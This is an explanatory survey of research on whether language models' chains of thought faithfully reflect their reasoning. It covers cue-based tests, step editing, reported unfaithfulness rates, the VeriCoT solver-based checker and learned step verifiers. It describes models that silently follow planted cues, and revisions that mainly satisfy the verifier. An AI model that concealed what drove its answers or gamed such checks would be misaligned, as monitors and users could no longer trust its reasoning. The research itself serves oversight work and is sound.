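# Checking, constraining or training: three ways to make a model's chain of thought trustworthy

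## What a chain of thought is and what can be checked about it

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model will typically write that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, then add up the three sides and answer 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answers. It also leaves a record that a doctor, an auditor or a safety team can read, and many readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought systems treat the chain as a means of interpreting the model. Researchers have built a range of systems to give readers better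 grounds for that trust, and the systems differ in which property of the chain they secure.

A model produces the chain one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the prompt and all the tokens so far as input and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the rule that assigns the probabilities is the policy, written π. Multiplying the token probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of that response, so the policy is also a distribution over complete chains c and answers a, given a prompt x:

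π(c, a | x) = π(c | x) · π(a | x, c)

The last factor matters most here because it shows that the answer depends directly on the prompt as well as on the chain. The prompt is still part of the input when the model writes the answer, so under this formula the information that determines a need not pass through c.

### Correct, valid, grounded, faithful

An answer is correct if it matches the truth. A chain is valid if each step follows logically from the premises and the earlier steps. It is grounded if the supplied evidence, such as a contract or retrieved web pages, supports each step. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A chain can have one of these properties and lack another.

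Barez and colleagues describe a chain in which the model writes that the triangle's hypotenuse is 16, but then adds 13 to the other sides, 5 and 12, and gets the correct perimeter of 30. The answer is correct, but the chain is invalid. It is also unfaithful, because the written 16 cannot have led to 30. Suppose instead that the model gets the theorem wrong, writes that the hypotenuse is 5 + 12 = 17, and answers 34. The answer is wrong and the step is invalid, but the chain may well be faithful, because 34 follows from the written mistake. To illustrate groundedness, suppose a leaflet sets a limit of four tablets a day, and the model writes that the limit is six and the patient took five, so the dose was within the limit. The inference is valid, but its first premise has no support in the leaflet.

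Real cases can be harder to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving a competition problem about which exponents n give an equation whole-number solutions. The model tried one set of numbers for n = 2, mentioned a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in the text, and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works.

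Papers use the word "faithfulness" in different ways. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its reasoning is also correct, so the chain that ends in 34 would not be faithful by their definition. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses the word for fidelity to a supplied source, which is groundedness in the sense above. In that paper's tests, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1% of its chains on what the paper calls opposing sources that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. Those answers are ungrounded, but the chains give a reason for the departure.

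Tests of faithfulness measure either verbalization (whether an influence on the answer is stated in the chain) or causal dependence (whether changing the chain's content changes the answer).

### A professor's opinion

Suppose a model is asked which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature: (A) iron, (B) gallium, (C) lead or (D) tin. It answers D. Someone then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before the question, and the model answers B. In its chain of thought, the model lists the melting points (about 30 °C for gallium, 232 °C for tin, 327 °C for lead and 1,538 °C for iron) and concludes that gallium's is the lowest, without mentioning the professor.

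Every figure in that chain is true, the conclusion follows, and the answer is right, so the chain would pass both a fact check and a logic check. But without the professor's sentence the model answers D, and a reader of the chain would not learn that the sentence changed the answer. Researchers call such a sentence a cue or a hint. The professor cue here follows *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which draws the suggested option at random from those the model did not choose, so the suggestion can be the right one. Other researchers always suggest a wrong option, in which case a chain that argues for it must contain a false premise or a faulty step.

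The gallium chain could have been produced in two ways. The cue may have fixed the answer as B from the start, so that the melting points played no part in it. Or the cue may have led the model to recall gallium's melting point, after which comparing the four numbers decided the answer, and the chain leaves out only the cue's role. The text is the same either way, so researchers intervene on the prompt or on the chain to distinguish the two.

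### Planting a cue

The cue test runs the model with and without the added sentence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) counts a case as influenced only if the answer changes to the one the cue suggested. A classifier, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought in each influenced case acknowledges the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

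A chain that omits the cue may still have contributed to the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the chains influenced by the cue did not mention it. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so those chains had contributed to the answer. They also sampled many chains per question. Under the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They conclude that much measured unfaithfulness is incompleteness, meaning that the model leaves things out when it compresses its computation into prose. That is a fair point about the model, but it is less helpful for monitoring, because a monitor usually has only one chain to read.

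The test can also be too generous, because a chain may mention the professor without recording a decision to go along with him. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore count only chains that state an intent to tailor the answer to the cue. Some apparent cue-following also reflects a model's inability to solve the question. When *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) restricted the test to questions that the models could solve without a cue, the rate at which they followed complex cues fell by roughly half.

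Finally, a planted cue reveals only the influence that the experimenter thought of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this criticism and reports many more unfaithful chains found without planted cues, including some that omit important parts of the model's decision.

### Editing the steps

The step-editing test changes the chain but not the prompt. Researchers delete a step, alter it or cut the chain short, then let the model continue from there. In the metals example, one could change gallium's melting point to 300 °C, which makes tin's the lowest in the chain. If the model now answers D, its answer depends on the chain. If it still answers B, either its answer did not depend on the figures or it corrected the false one without saying so.

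Deleting steps can understate how much an answer depends on the chain, because chains repeat information. If a chain states the same fact three times, removing one of them may change nothing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) formalizes this as a bound. If a chain contains k copies of the needed information, at most about 1 in k steps will look necessary. By that reasoning, the finding that 37% of steps were necessary in a MiniMax model is compatible with the answer depending on a chain that states most things about three times.

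Replacing the content of a step tends to err the other way, by overstating how much the answer depends on that step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared it with activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged and swaps the model's internal activations at a chosen place. Their tasks were chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. For each step, they prepared a second run in which that step yielded a different name, copied the activations at that name into the original run, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the different name implied. For Qwen3-4B, it did in 76.9% of cases, against 83% when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which is roughly the most the method could show. Editing the text on the same items flipped 88.2% of answers. A likely reason for the gap is that the model follows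 the edited text even when it had originally computed the answer another way. The overstatement was largest on the easiest items, at 20 percentage points. The tasks were synthetic and the models small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary mathematics or code.

How much the answer depends on the chain varies from step to step, which also complicates tests that cut the chain short. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared cuts at confabulated steps with cuts at matched control steps from the same chain. Cuts at confabulated steps more often left the answer's correctness unchanged or improved it, which suggests that many of these steps come after the model has already reached an answer.

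However, no edit to the chain would reveal the professor's cue. If the comparison of melting points decided the answer, the gallium chain passes the step-editing test even though the cue remains hidden.

### Measured rates

Arcuschin and colleagues provide the main earlier measurement on unmodified prompts. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. Answering No to both is contradictory, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most of the time. In one chain it compared hemispheres, and in the other it dismissed "south of" as meaningless for places so far apart. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards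 Yes or No on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, 13.49%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had the lowest, 0.04%, or two pairs. The researchers describe such consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A pair could also be flagged because the model recalls different facts when the wording changes, though in a median of 18% of flagged pairs the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

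The 2026 work concentrates on open-weight reasoning models, whose chains anyone can inspect. Young gave 12 of them 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of cue, always pointing to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a cue influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the professor cue less often than most, at 53.9%, and a false claim that they had given the same answer before least often, at 35.5%. The rate was 79.4% for cues that presented the answer as stolen from an answer key, perhaps because training encourages models to flag misconduct.

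Gema and colleagues tested 15 models in conditions closer to how people deploy models as agents. Their cues revealed a user's leanings, such as political ones, either explicitly in a plain summary or implicitly in raw emails and chat messages, and appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models were less likely to state their decision to tailor the answer when the cue was implicit, and also when it came from a tool. The drop for tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* is more encouraging. All eleven of its models sometimes followed simple cues silently, but all except Qwen3.5-122B rarely did so with complex cues.

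In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started a model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed passage supporting a different answer from the model's own, then let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to hold one position from reasoning to answer, or explain any change, both with and without the passage. The passage also had to shift the position of the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of evaluated cases failed, mostly because the model changed position without explanation after the passage, for example by returning to the right answer. Under this definition, a model that openly identifies the flaw and keeps its original position also fails, because its position didn't shift. The figure is therefore hard to read as a rate of misleading chains.

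### One model, many rates

The choice of classifier can change a result by more than most differences between models. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A list of keyword patterns rated 74.4% of them faithful, the same patterns combined with a panel of three language models rated 82.6% faithful, and a Claude Sonnet 4 judge rated 69.7% faithful. On the professor cue, the panel version accepted 97.3% of chains and the Sonnet judge 53.9%, because most chains mentioned the professor but the judge was checking whether the answer relied on him. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the panel and seventh under the judge.

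Tests of DeepSeek-R1 have given widely different results. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported one of these results in 2025, from a cue test with less explicit cues.

| Test | What the figure counts | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed questions, Arcuschin and colleagues | Pairs flagged as unfaithful, out of all pairs | 0.37% |
| Cue test, Chen and colleagues | Influenced chains that acknowledge the cue | 39% |
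| Cue test, Sonnet judge, Young | Influenced chains that acknowledge the cue | 74.8% |
| Cue test, patterns and panel, Young | Influenced chains that acknowledge the cue | 94.8% |
| Step removal on school mathematics, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* | Steps whose removal changes the answer | 91% |

Part of the spread comes from using different denominators. Under the Sonnet judge, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's influenced chains hide the cue, but the written cues changed its answer in only about half of the runs, so the cue has a hidden influence in roughly 12% of all runs with a written cue. The rest of the spread comes from measuring different things. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 84.9% in Young's cue test and 27.5% in Han and colleagues' test. Both scores can be accurate, since a model may mention a professor and still correct a planted error without saying so. Comparisons between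 models are safest within one test and one classifier, but even then a different classifier may reverse the result.

Developers can try to make chains more trustworthy at three points. Post-hoc verification uses a verifier to accept or reject the finished chain c, without changing the policy π. Constrained decoding works during generation, by blocking any token or step that would break a stated rule. Training changes π before generation, by rewarding chains that pass a check, that disclose influences, or that the answer depends on.

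## VeriCoT: checking each step with a logic solver

VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks finished chains of thought about ordinary documents, such as tax statutes and medical abstracts. A language model translates each step of the chain into a logical formula. A solver, a program that uses fixed rules to work out what follows from a set of formulas, then tests whether the step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. VeriCoT therefore mainly tests validity. It also tests groundedness to some extent, because it records whether each premise came from the question, the document or common sense.

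### Charlie's benefits

In the paper's running example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The model answers yes in four steps.

| Step in the chain | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | F1: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | P1, from the question: the same as F1 |
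| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | F2: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | P2, from common sense: ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | F3: ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | P3, from the document: the same as F3, but with age(x, 2023) < 21 |
| So Charlie qualifies in 2023 | F4: Qualifies(charlie) | None |

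In these formulas ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀x means "for every x" and ∃y means "there is a y".

Researchers call the translation from sentences to formulas autoformalization. VeriCoT's translator (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) first tries to express a step with the names it has already defined, such as *charlie* and *birthYear*. No earlier formula refers to anyone's age, so for the second reasoning step the translator declares an *age* function and tries again. It can extend the vocabulary this way up to three times. If it still cannot express the step, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable and moves on.

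The solver, Z3, determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, and VeriCoT uses this for both of its logical tests. Let K stand for everything established so far. A new formula F contradicts K if K and F cannot be true together. K entails F, written K ⊨ F, if K and the negation of F cannot be true together, because F then holds whenever K does. VeriCoT checks for contradiction first and records an error if it finds one. It then checks for entailment, and if K entails F, it adds F to K and goes on to the next step.

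Charlie's second step neither contradicts K nor follows from it, because the solver has no built-in meaning for *age* and nothing yet connects it to a birth year. VeriCoT then prompts the language model for premises that would support the step. It translates each premise, discards any that contradict K, joins the rest into one premise P, and tests whether K and P together entail F. If they don't, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded. Here the model generates the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, F2 follows. In the third step, the chain's rule covers fewer children than the document's rule, so the document's rule entails it. The last step follows from the earlier ones with no new premise.

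A language model could justify almost any step by generating a convenient false premise. Feng and colleagues give the example of a premise that the sky is purple. To catch such premises, they add an optional check that uses another model call as a judge. It assesses whether the document supports the premises taken from it and whether common-sense premises are acceptable in context.

### If the model had written "at most 15"

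If the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the final answer would still be right, because a 15-year-old living with a parent also qualifies. Checking only the answer would therefore miss the mistake.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction with P2. As printed, however, P2 only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, so a 14-year-old Charlie would satisfy both P2 and the mistaken step. The solver would find neither a contradiction nor an entailment, and VeriCoT would count the step as ungrounded. To get a contradiction, it would also need a lower limit, such as age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1, which makes Charlie at least 17. The chain fails either way, but the error report differs. The published algorithm adds an ungrounded step to K anyway, so the later steps could still pass and the report would point to the step that introduced the problem.

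The mistake could also go undetected. The language model, when asked to support "at most 15", might generate the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year minus three. This premise is false, but the solver would accept it because it is consistent with everything in K and entails the step. Only the judge could reject it.

The contradiction check also compares a step only with the premises extracted so far, which may be a small part of the document. In one problem from ProofWriter, a dataset of small invented worlds described by facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a mouse visits a rabbit. It answered correctly, but one step said in passing that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. VeriCoT marked this step as ungrounded, although the supplied text contradicts it by stating that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT had not needed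 the sentence about the rabbit as a premise, so it was not in K and the solver could not use it.

### Pass rates and precision

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 BioASQ questions (biomedical, with research abstracts as context) and 367 SARA questions (cases in tax law). In the table below, the pass rate is the share of chains that VeriCoT accepts, verified precision is the share of accepted chains with a correct answer, and task accuracy is the share of all chains with a correct answer. The last column is calculated from the other three.

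| Dataset | Pass rate | Verified precision | Task accuracy | Accuracy of rejected chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, accepted chains were right 94% of the time and rejected ones 61%, so acceptance is informative. On BioASQ, the gap is only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance with 86 accepted chains. The eight-point gap on SARA is also uncertain, because it is based on about 56 accepted chains. Question difficulty may also explain some of the difference between accepted and rejected chains, if easy questions produce chains that are easier to formalize.

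Low coverage leaves most of the checking to the user. Out of 100 SARA questions, VeriCoT would accept about 15 chains, and about 13 of those would have the right answer. Someone would still have to review the other 85, even though about 67 of them would also be right, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The user does get a list of premises for each chain, and deciding whether to accept a stated premise is easier than noticing an unstated one.

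Coverage is low partly because one failed step is enough to reject a chain. If each step had an independent 85% chance of passing, a five-step chain would pass only 44% of the time. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure.

Most of VeriCoT's coverage depends on premises that a language model wrote. When Feng and colleagues switched off premise generation, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Two rival methods that also translate reasoning into logic accepted at most 14.8% of chains on any dataset. On SARA, both had higher verified precision than VeriCoT, at 92.0% and 94.1%, but on far fewer chains. The judge, also a language model, rated 93.5% of the premises attributed to the document on SARA as supported by it, but only 83.9% of the common-sense premises there as acceptable. A different judge can give very different figures, as Young's comparison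 of classifiers showed for cue tests.

### Sending the errors back to the model

When a chain fails, VeriCoT can return the formulas, premises and error reports to the model and prompt it to revise the chain. The results below are for the base variant, which leaves out the judge's assessments.

| Dataset | Pass rate | Verified precision | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
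| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Self-correction raised pass rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, but task accuracy changed by less than 2 points and fell on ProofWriter. Self-correction therefore mostly makes chains acceptable to the verifier and does little to correct answers. Verified precision fell slightly on ProofWriter and SARA. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose by 14.9 points, while the share of chains that were both accepted and correct rose by 11.6 points, so only about 78% of the net additional accepted chains had the right answer. Including the judge's assessments in the feedback made little difference overall, and verified precision then fell on all three datasets.

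In one of the paper's examples, a SARA case about a farm worker, the model noted in one step that there might be jurisdictional implications because the employer was American. VeriCoT's formulas can't express that something might be true, so it marked the step as untranslatable. The model dropped the step, and the revised chain passed. The answer didn't depend on that caveat, but a lawyer might have wanted to see it. A verifier that can't express uncertainty encourages a model to omit such caveats.

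The other case concerns whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The original chain put the size limit for these pores at 1,000 daltons and then concluded that they let therapeutic macromolecules through. One of VeriCoT's premises was that such macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so it correctly reported a contradiction. The revised chain relies instead on Cx43 channels, a type of connexin hemichannel, and Feng and colleagues report that it passes. But its premises still limit all connexin hemichannels to 1,000 daltons while letting macromolecules above that weight through Cx43 channels. The solver does not detect this conflict only because none of the published formulas states that a macromolecule exists.

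### Verified chains as training data

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to select training data for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept those that passed both the solver and the judge, and fine-tuned the small model on them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on randomly chosen chains from the same source.

VeriCoT then added preference training with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Each pair consisted of a verified chain, which was the preferred response, and a chain sampled later for the same question that failed verification.

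| Training | BioASQ: pass rate | BioASQ: precision | BioASQ: accuracy | ProofWriter: pass rate | ProofWriter: precision | ProofWriter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 83.1% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 76.7% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Verified chains | 22.9% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 81.5% | 51.1% |
| Verified chains, then preference training | 26.8% | 83.5% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

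Training the small model to imitate verified chains raised the pass rate of its own chains by only 0.1 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on ProofWriter, where random chains did slightly better. Accuracy improved more, beating training on random chains by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 on ProofWriter. The paper attributes this to verified chains ending in correct answers more often, so the verifier can pick out good examples when nobody has labelled the answers. That is useful, but it differs from teaching a model to reason validly.

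Preference training raised the pass rate by 3.9 points on BioASQ and 4.6 on ProofWriter, probably because the model could learn from the contrast between failed and passing chains. On BioASQ, however, precision and accuracy fell slightly. Other researchers use a solver's verdict directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### What an accepted chain guarantees

If VeriCoT accepts a chain with inferred premises P and formulas F1 to Fn, and Z3 works correctly, then it has proved that P ⊨ Fi for every step i, meaning that the formalized chain follows from the premises. Because the proof covers only the formulas, VeriCoT cannot guarantee that the original text or its premises are correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may misrepresent a step and that a premise may be unfounded.

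The proof also does not show what caused the answer. VeriCoT could accept the gallium chain, with the melting points as common-sense premises, even though that chain leaves out the professor's influence. VeriCoT never changes the prompt or the chain to see whether the answer changes. Its verdict depends only on the context and the chain's text, so it would be the same if a person had written the chain. Self-correction further weakens the chain's link to the original answer, because the model writes the revised chain after answering and reading the error report.

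### When the translation is wrong

A mistranslation can leave the verdict unchanged. Suppose the translator had written "under 21" in the benefits rule as age ≤ 21. Every step in Charlie's chain would still pass, because he is at most 18. The error would matter only for someone aged exactly 21, whom the formula would wrongly include. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness, where "unfaithfulness" means that a formula departs from the text's meaning. The paper argues that common safeguards, such as type checks, repeated sampling and translating the formula back into words, reliably reject malformed formulas but cannot tell a correct formula from an incorrect one when both give the same verdict.

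The best available measurement of the gap comes from mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. For every system, Lean accepted more translations as well formed than kept the original meaning, and the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The paper's own agent had the largest gap: Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% were judged to have the right meaning. Based on human labels, 23.8 of those 29.5 points came from real translation errors and the rest from an overly strict judge. Feedback from Lean improved the agent's results on both measures, but nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. VeriCoT's self-correction may carry a similar risk, since it also rewards whatever passes the formal check.

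These rates do not carry over directly to VeriCoT, which translates simpler sentences into a different formal language. Its translator also dates from 2024, and newer models seem to do better. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 judged translations by two models released after it, and the paper classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as translation errors. Reference translations can also be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found significant errors in the logical annotations of two benchmarks, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of three models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

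Translating a rule into logic and back can help catch mistranslations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas statutes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Under their full repair system, rules that failed the equivalence check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed. Equivalent formulas are good evidence of a faithful translation, but a model can also produce them by misreading a phrase the same way twice.

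Another option is to have a language model compare the text with the formula, which makes the translation more reliable but still leaves it outside the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for fabricated premises, mistranslations and omissions. A manual check of 50 sampled cases found that the model had missed six errors, including uses of the wrong predicate, and had flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the right one.

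### More coverage or a different guarantee

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) drops the rule that one failed step rejects the whole chain. A model writes a proof in which each step cites the premises and earlier steps it relies on. The theorem prover Prover9 tests each step separately, and the system keeps those that Prover9 can prove. Across three benchmarks, an average of 4.1 out of 4.4 steps per problem passed.

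The system uses the surviving steps only when the model's own verdict is "uncertain". Prover9 then tries to prove the hypothesis or its negation from the premises and those steps. Across all the tests, this corrected 326 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. On FOLIO, average accuracy reached 88.4%, against 83.1% for the strongest rival method. The model's initial verdict on FOLIO was right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% of the time when only some did.

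This mainly improves coverage. As in VeriCoT, each surviving step is guaranteed relative to its translation, but the system returns the model's "true" or "false" verdict without certifying it. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from formalizations that contradicted themselves, from which a prover can derive anything. VeriCoT guards against this by discarding candidate premises that contradict what it has already established. Canoğlu and Qara say they do not assume that validated steps explain the model's internal reasoning.

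Typed chain of thought replaces the logical test with a narrower one. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 write solutions to school mathematics problems as small programs. A checker tests whether each operation receives the right type of input, whether the units match, and whether a path leads from the given numbers to the answer. For a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, the program multiplies 6 by 20 and adds 67 to get 187. A program that subtracted 67 would get the wrong answer, but its types and units would still match. The guarantee is therefore weaker than entailment, and even the strict version of the check accepts programs in which up to a fifth of the rule applications fail.

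Even so, under the strict version of the check, 91.6% of accepted solutions had the correct answer, compared with 42.4% of rejected ones. The strict version accepted at least one solution for 56.3% of 199 questions. The solution counts add up to 1,200, about twice what three samples per question would give, so these figures may not all describe the same set of runs. Perrier presents a well-typed chain as a certificate of "computational faithfulness", but concedes that the chains in the experiments do not necessarily drive the model's answer.

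*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking whether the model used the facts that support its reasoning. Like VeriCoT, it translates the context and the steps into logical statements, but it adds counterfactual attribution, which estimates which facts in the context the model relied on when it wrote each step. A solver and a language-model judge then test each step both against the full context and against those facts alone. A step that the document supports can still fail the second test if the model does not appear to have used the supporting facts. The method also scores whether the step helps to reach the answer, and combines the three results into one faithfulness score. On three question-answering datasets, it outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring.

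That gives a user some evidence about the model as well as the text, but the assurance is weaker. The final score is not a proof, because the attribution is an estimate and part of the verdict comes from a language model. The method could trace a step to the professor's opinion only if it treated that opinion as one of the facts in the context.

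## Learned verifiers and detectors of unfaithful chains

VeriCoT can accept only the steps it can translate into logic. A learned verifier is a neural network, usually a language model, trained on examples to recognize correct steps. It works directly on the text, so it can judge almost any chain, but its verdict is a prediction, not a proof. Researchers train other networks for a different task, predicting whether a chain is faithful. A good verifier should accept the gallium chain, but a good faithfulness detector should flag it for leaving out the professor's influence.

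### Where step labels come from

Process reward models are the best-known step checkers. They score every step of a chain, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Training one requires many labeled steps, which developers get in several ways. Human experts can read a chain and mark the first error, but this is slow and expensive. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the known correct answer. This is cheaper but indirect, since a model can recover from a false step or go wrong after a sound one. A strong language model can also judge the steps, either to produce labels or as the verifier itself.

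*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses for the resulting scores. Developers can use them to pick the best of several complete solutions, to steer a search over partial solutions, or to reward the model during training, which is the only use that changes the model's policy.

### What a learned verifier can guarantee

Balcan and colleagues define a verifier as a function h that takes a problem x and the first ℓ steps of a chain, and outputs YES or NO. YES means that step ℓ is correct given the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those are correct. To check a whole chain, one applies h to the first step, then to the first two, and so on. The first NO marks the first error, and the verifier accepts the chain if it never outputs NO.

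The verifier learns from a stream of chains. For each one it predicts where the first error is, and an expert then reveals the right answer. The theorems hold for any stream, which matters because a generator that responds to the verifier's feedback may soon write chains unlike those in any fixed training set. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step, by placing the first error too late or finding none, and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct step by placing the error too early. Soundness mistakes usually do more harm, because later steps build on the wrong one, whereas the generator can try again after a correct step is rejected.

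All the guarantees assume that the class H of candidate verifiers contains one that agrees with the expert on every step. A learner can then judge each step by majority vote among the candidates that fit the labels so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or nine for 1,000 candidates.

Ruling out soundness mistakes can lead to many more completeness mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 possible chains is wrong, and that each of 1,000 candidate verifiers rejects a different chain. A learner that must never accept the wrong chain has to reject each one until the expert clears it, and may make 999 completeness mistakes. If it may make a single soundness mistake, it can accept every chain until the wrong one turns up, and make only that mistake. In other cases, a strict learner makes fewer mistakes. In a puzzle about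 ferrying items across a river, a verifier can accept only the crossings it knows to be legal and add a new one whenever the expert overrules a rejection. It never accepts an illegal crossing, and it wrongly rejects each legal crossing at most once.

For any class H and any budget of k soundness mistakes, the general theorem defines a number m, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. Some learner stays within the budget and makes at most m mistakes in total, and no deterministic learner with the same budget can guarantee fewer.

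A second theorem concerns using the verifier to improve a weak generator. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step. It will then get a ten-step chain entirely right about once in 1,000 attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model has up to ten tries at each, the chance of a fully correct chain rises to 99%. Learned verifiers are not perfect, so the theorem bounds two kinds of failure:

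- The system outputs a chain with a wrong step on at most a share ε_s of problems. This share depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes and is zero if it never makes any.
- The system answers "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ of problems. Here γ is the share of problems on which, after any correct partial chain, at least one available generator has a reasonable chance of writing a correct next step. ε_c depends on completeness mistakes, and δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance.

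These bounds concern only whether steps are correct. If the expert approves true but irrelevant remarks, the system may produce a chain of them that never reaches a solution. Balcan and colleagues therefore note that the expert must also reject steps that make no progress if the chain is to solve the problem.

They also prove that the source of the training chains matters. In their example, a generator behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, and then often proposes one particular wrong step. This never happens in recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier, so a verifier trained only on those recordings has no examples of what follows its own mistakes. With m recordings and a verifier class of VC dimension d, its soundness error is at least of order d/m, unless it makes completeness errors at a constant rate. Training on chains that arise from the verifier's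 own verdicts reduces the soundness error to roughly 1/m.

### Long chains

A reasoning model's chain of thought is hard to check step by step because the model may try several approaches, abandon some and recalculate others. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses DeepSeek-V3 to summarize each chain, keeping only the steps that contribute to the final answer. The OPV verifier then reads the summary and gives the position of the first wrong step, or reports that there is none, with an explanation.

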